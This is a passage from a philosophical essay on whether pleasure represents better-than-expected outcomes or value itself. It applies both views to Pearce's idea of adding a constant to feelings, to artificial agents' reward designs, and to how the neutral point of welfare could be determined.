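In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that pleasure represents a net increase in the satisfaction of one's desires, compared with what one expected. By contrast, Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence represents value itself, roughly as vision represents size. On this view, a hot bath seems good without the bather having to judge that it is.

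If Schroeder is right, an agent that predicts its rewards correctly and has accurate feelings can't feel good on average, because its rewards don't exceed its expectations on average. Carruthers's view implies that such an agent can feel good for as long as its life is good. A designer who agreed with Carruthers therefore wouldn't need to tamper with the agent's expectations, and would do better to give it a good life and let it learn.

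Both theories treat feelings as representations, which can be wrong, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Pearce's constant could therefore produce lasting pleasure even if Schroeder is right. The person would have a permanent false impression that things were going 3 better than expected. On Carruthers's theory, the constant would make everything seem 3 better than it used to. That might be an error, or it might correct a gloomy view of a life that was good all along.

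Each theory has trouble with a familiar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure notes that pleasure can be a stable background to the experience of someone with a cheerful temperament. Such a person doesn't seem to be constantly surprised by how well things are going, so on Schroeder's theory, her cheerfulness would have to be a lasting mistake. On Carruthers's theory, it needs explaining why a pay rise stops seeming so good although the employee knows the money is worth as much as before. If her sense of value shifts because the brain can represent only a limited range of values, her feelings adapt for a reason that has little to do with predicting her salary. To remove the adaptation, a designer would then have to widen the range or sharpen the resolution.

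Recent artificial agents illustrate both possibilities. The goal-directed agent that Hilpert and colleagues published in 2026 stays at +1 while it remains at its goal, as a designer who agreed with Carruthers would want. Gershman's agent loses interest in a goal once it can predict success, which fits Schroeder's view. In each case the researchers chose the formula, and running the program can't show whether that formula identifies a feeling.

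### What fixes the neutral point

Pearce wants people to live entirely on the pleasant side of neutral, so adding a constant to their feelings is enough only if it makes all of them pleasant. The constant doesn't change an agent's choices, so an observer can't tell from choices between ordinary options whether the agent's feelings run from 1 to 5 or from −5 to −1.

One possible test is to offer the agent a pause during which it feels nothing. If its feelings run from 1 to 5, it loses by pausing, and if they run from −5 to −1, it gains. The test works only if the agent chooses based on how it feels. People have evolved a fear of death that may have little to do with how pleasant their lives are, and a designer could similarly make an agent dislike pauses without improving how it feels while running.

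On another view, a feeling is unpleasant if it drives the agent to escape and pleasant if it leads the agent to carry on. This creates a problem for Pearce's design. If touching a hot pan lowers someone's feeling from 5 to 1 and she drops the pan as fast as anyone else would, then the 1 counts as pain on this view. If she doesn't drop it, she gets burned, as Cameron does.

Pearce has two possible replies. People often leave something pleasant for something better, such as a good party for a better one, so a drive to change one's situation doesn't prove that the situation feels bad. The hot pan is harder to explain because the hand must move quickly, but a fast response may not require a feeling at all. BLTC suggests that machines and implants could eventually do what unpleasant feelings do now. If a device pulled the hand away, pleasant feelings would only have to guide slower decisions,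 such as which job to take.

None of this shows where zero lies for an existing person or agent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably tell which individuals have lifetime welfare above zero. A designer who added 3 to an agent's feelings might have moved them from between 1 and 5 to between 4 and 8, or from constant misery, between −5 and −1, to between −2 and 2, which is still unpleasant half the time.
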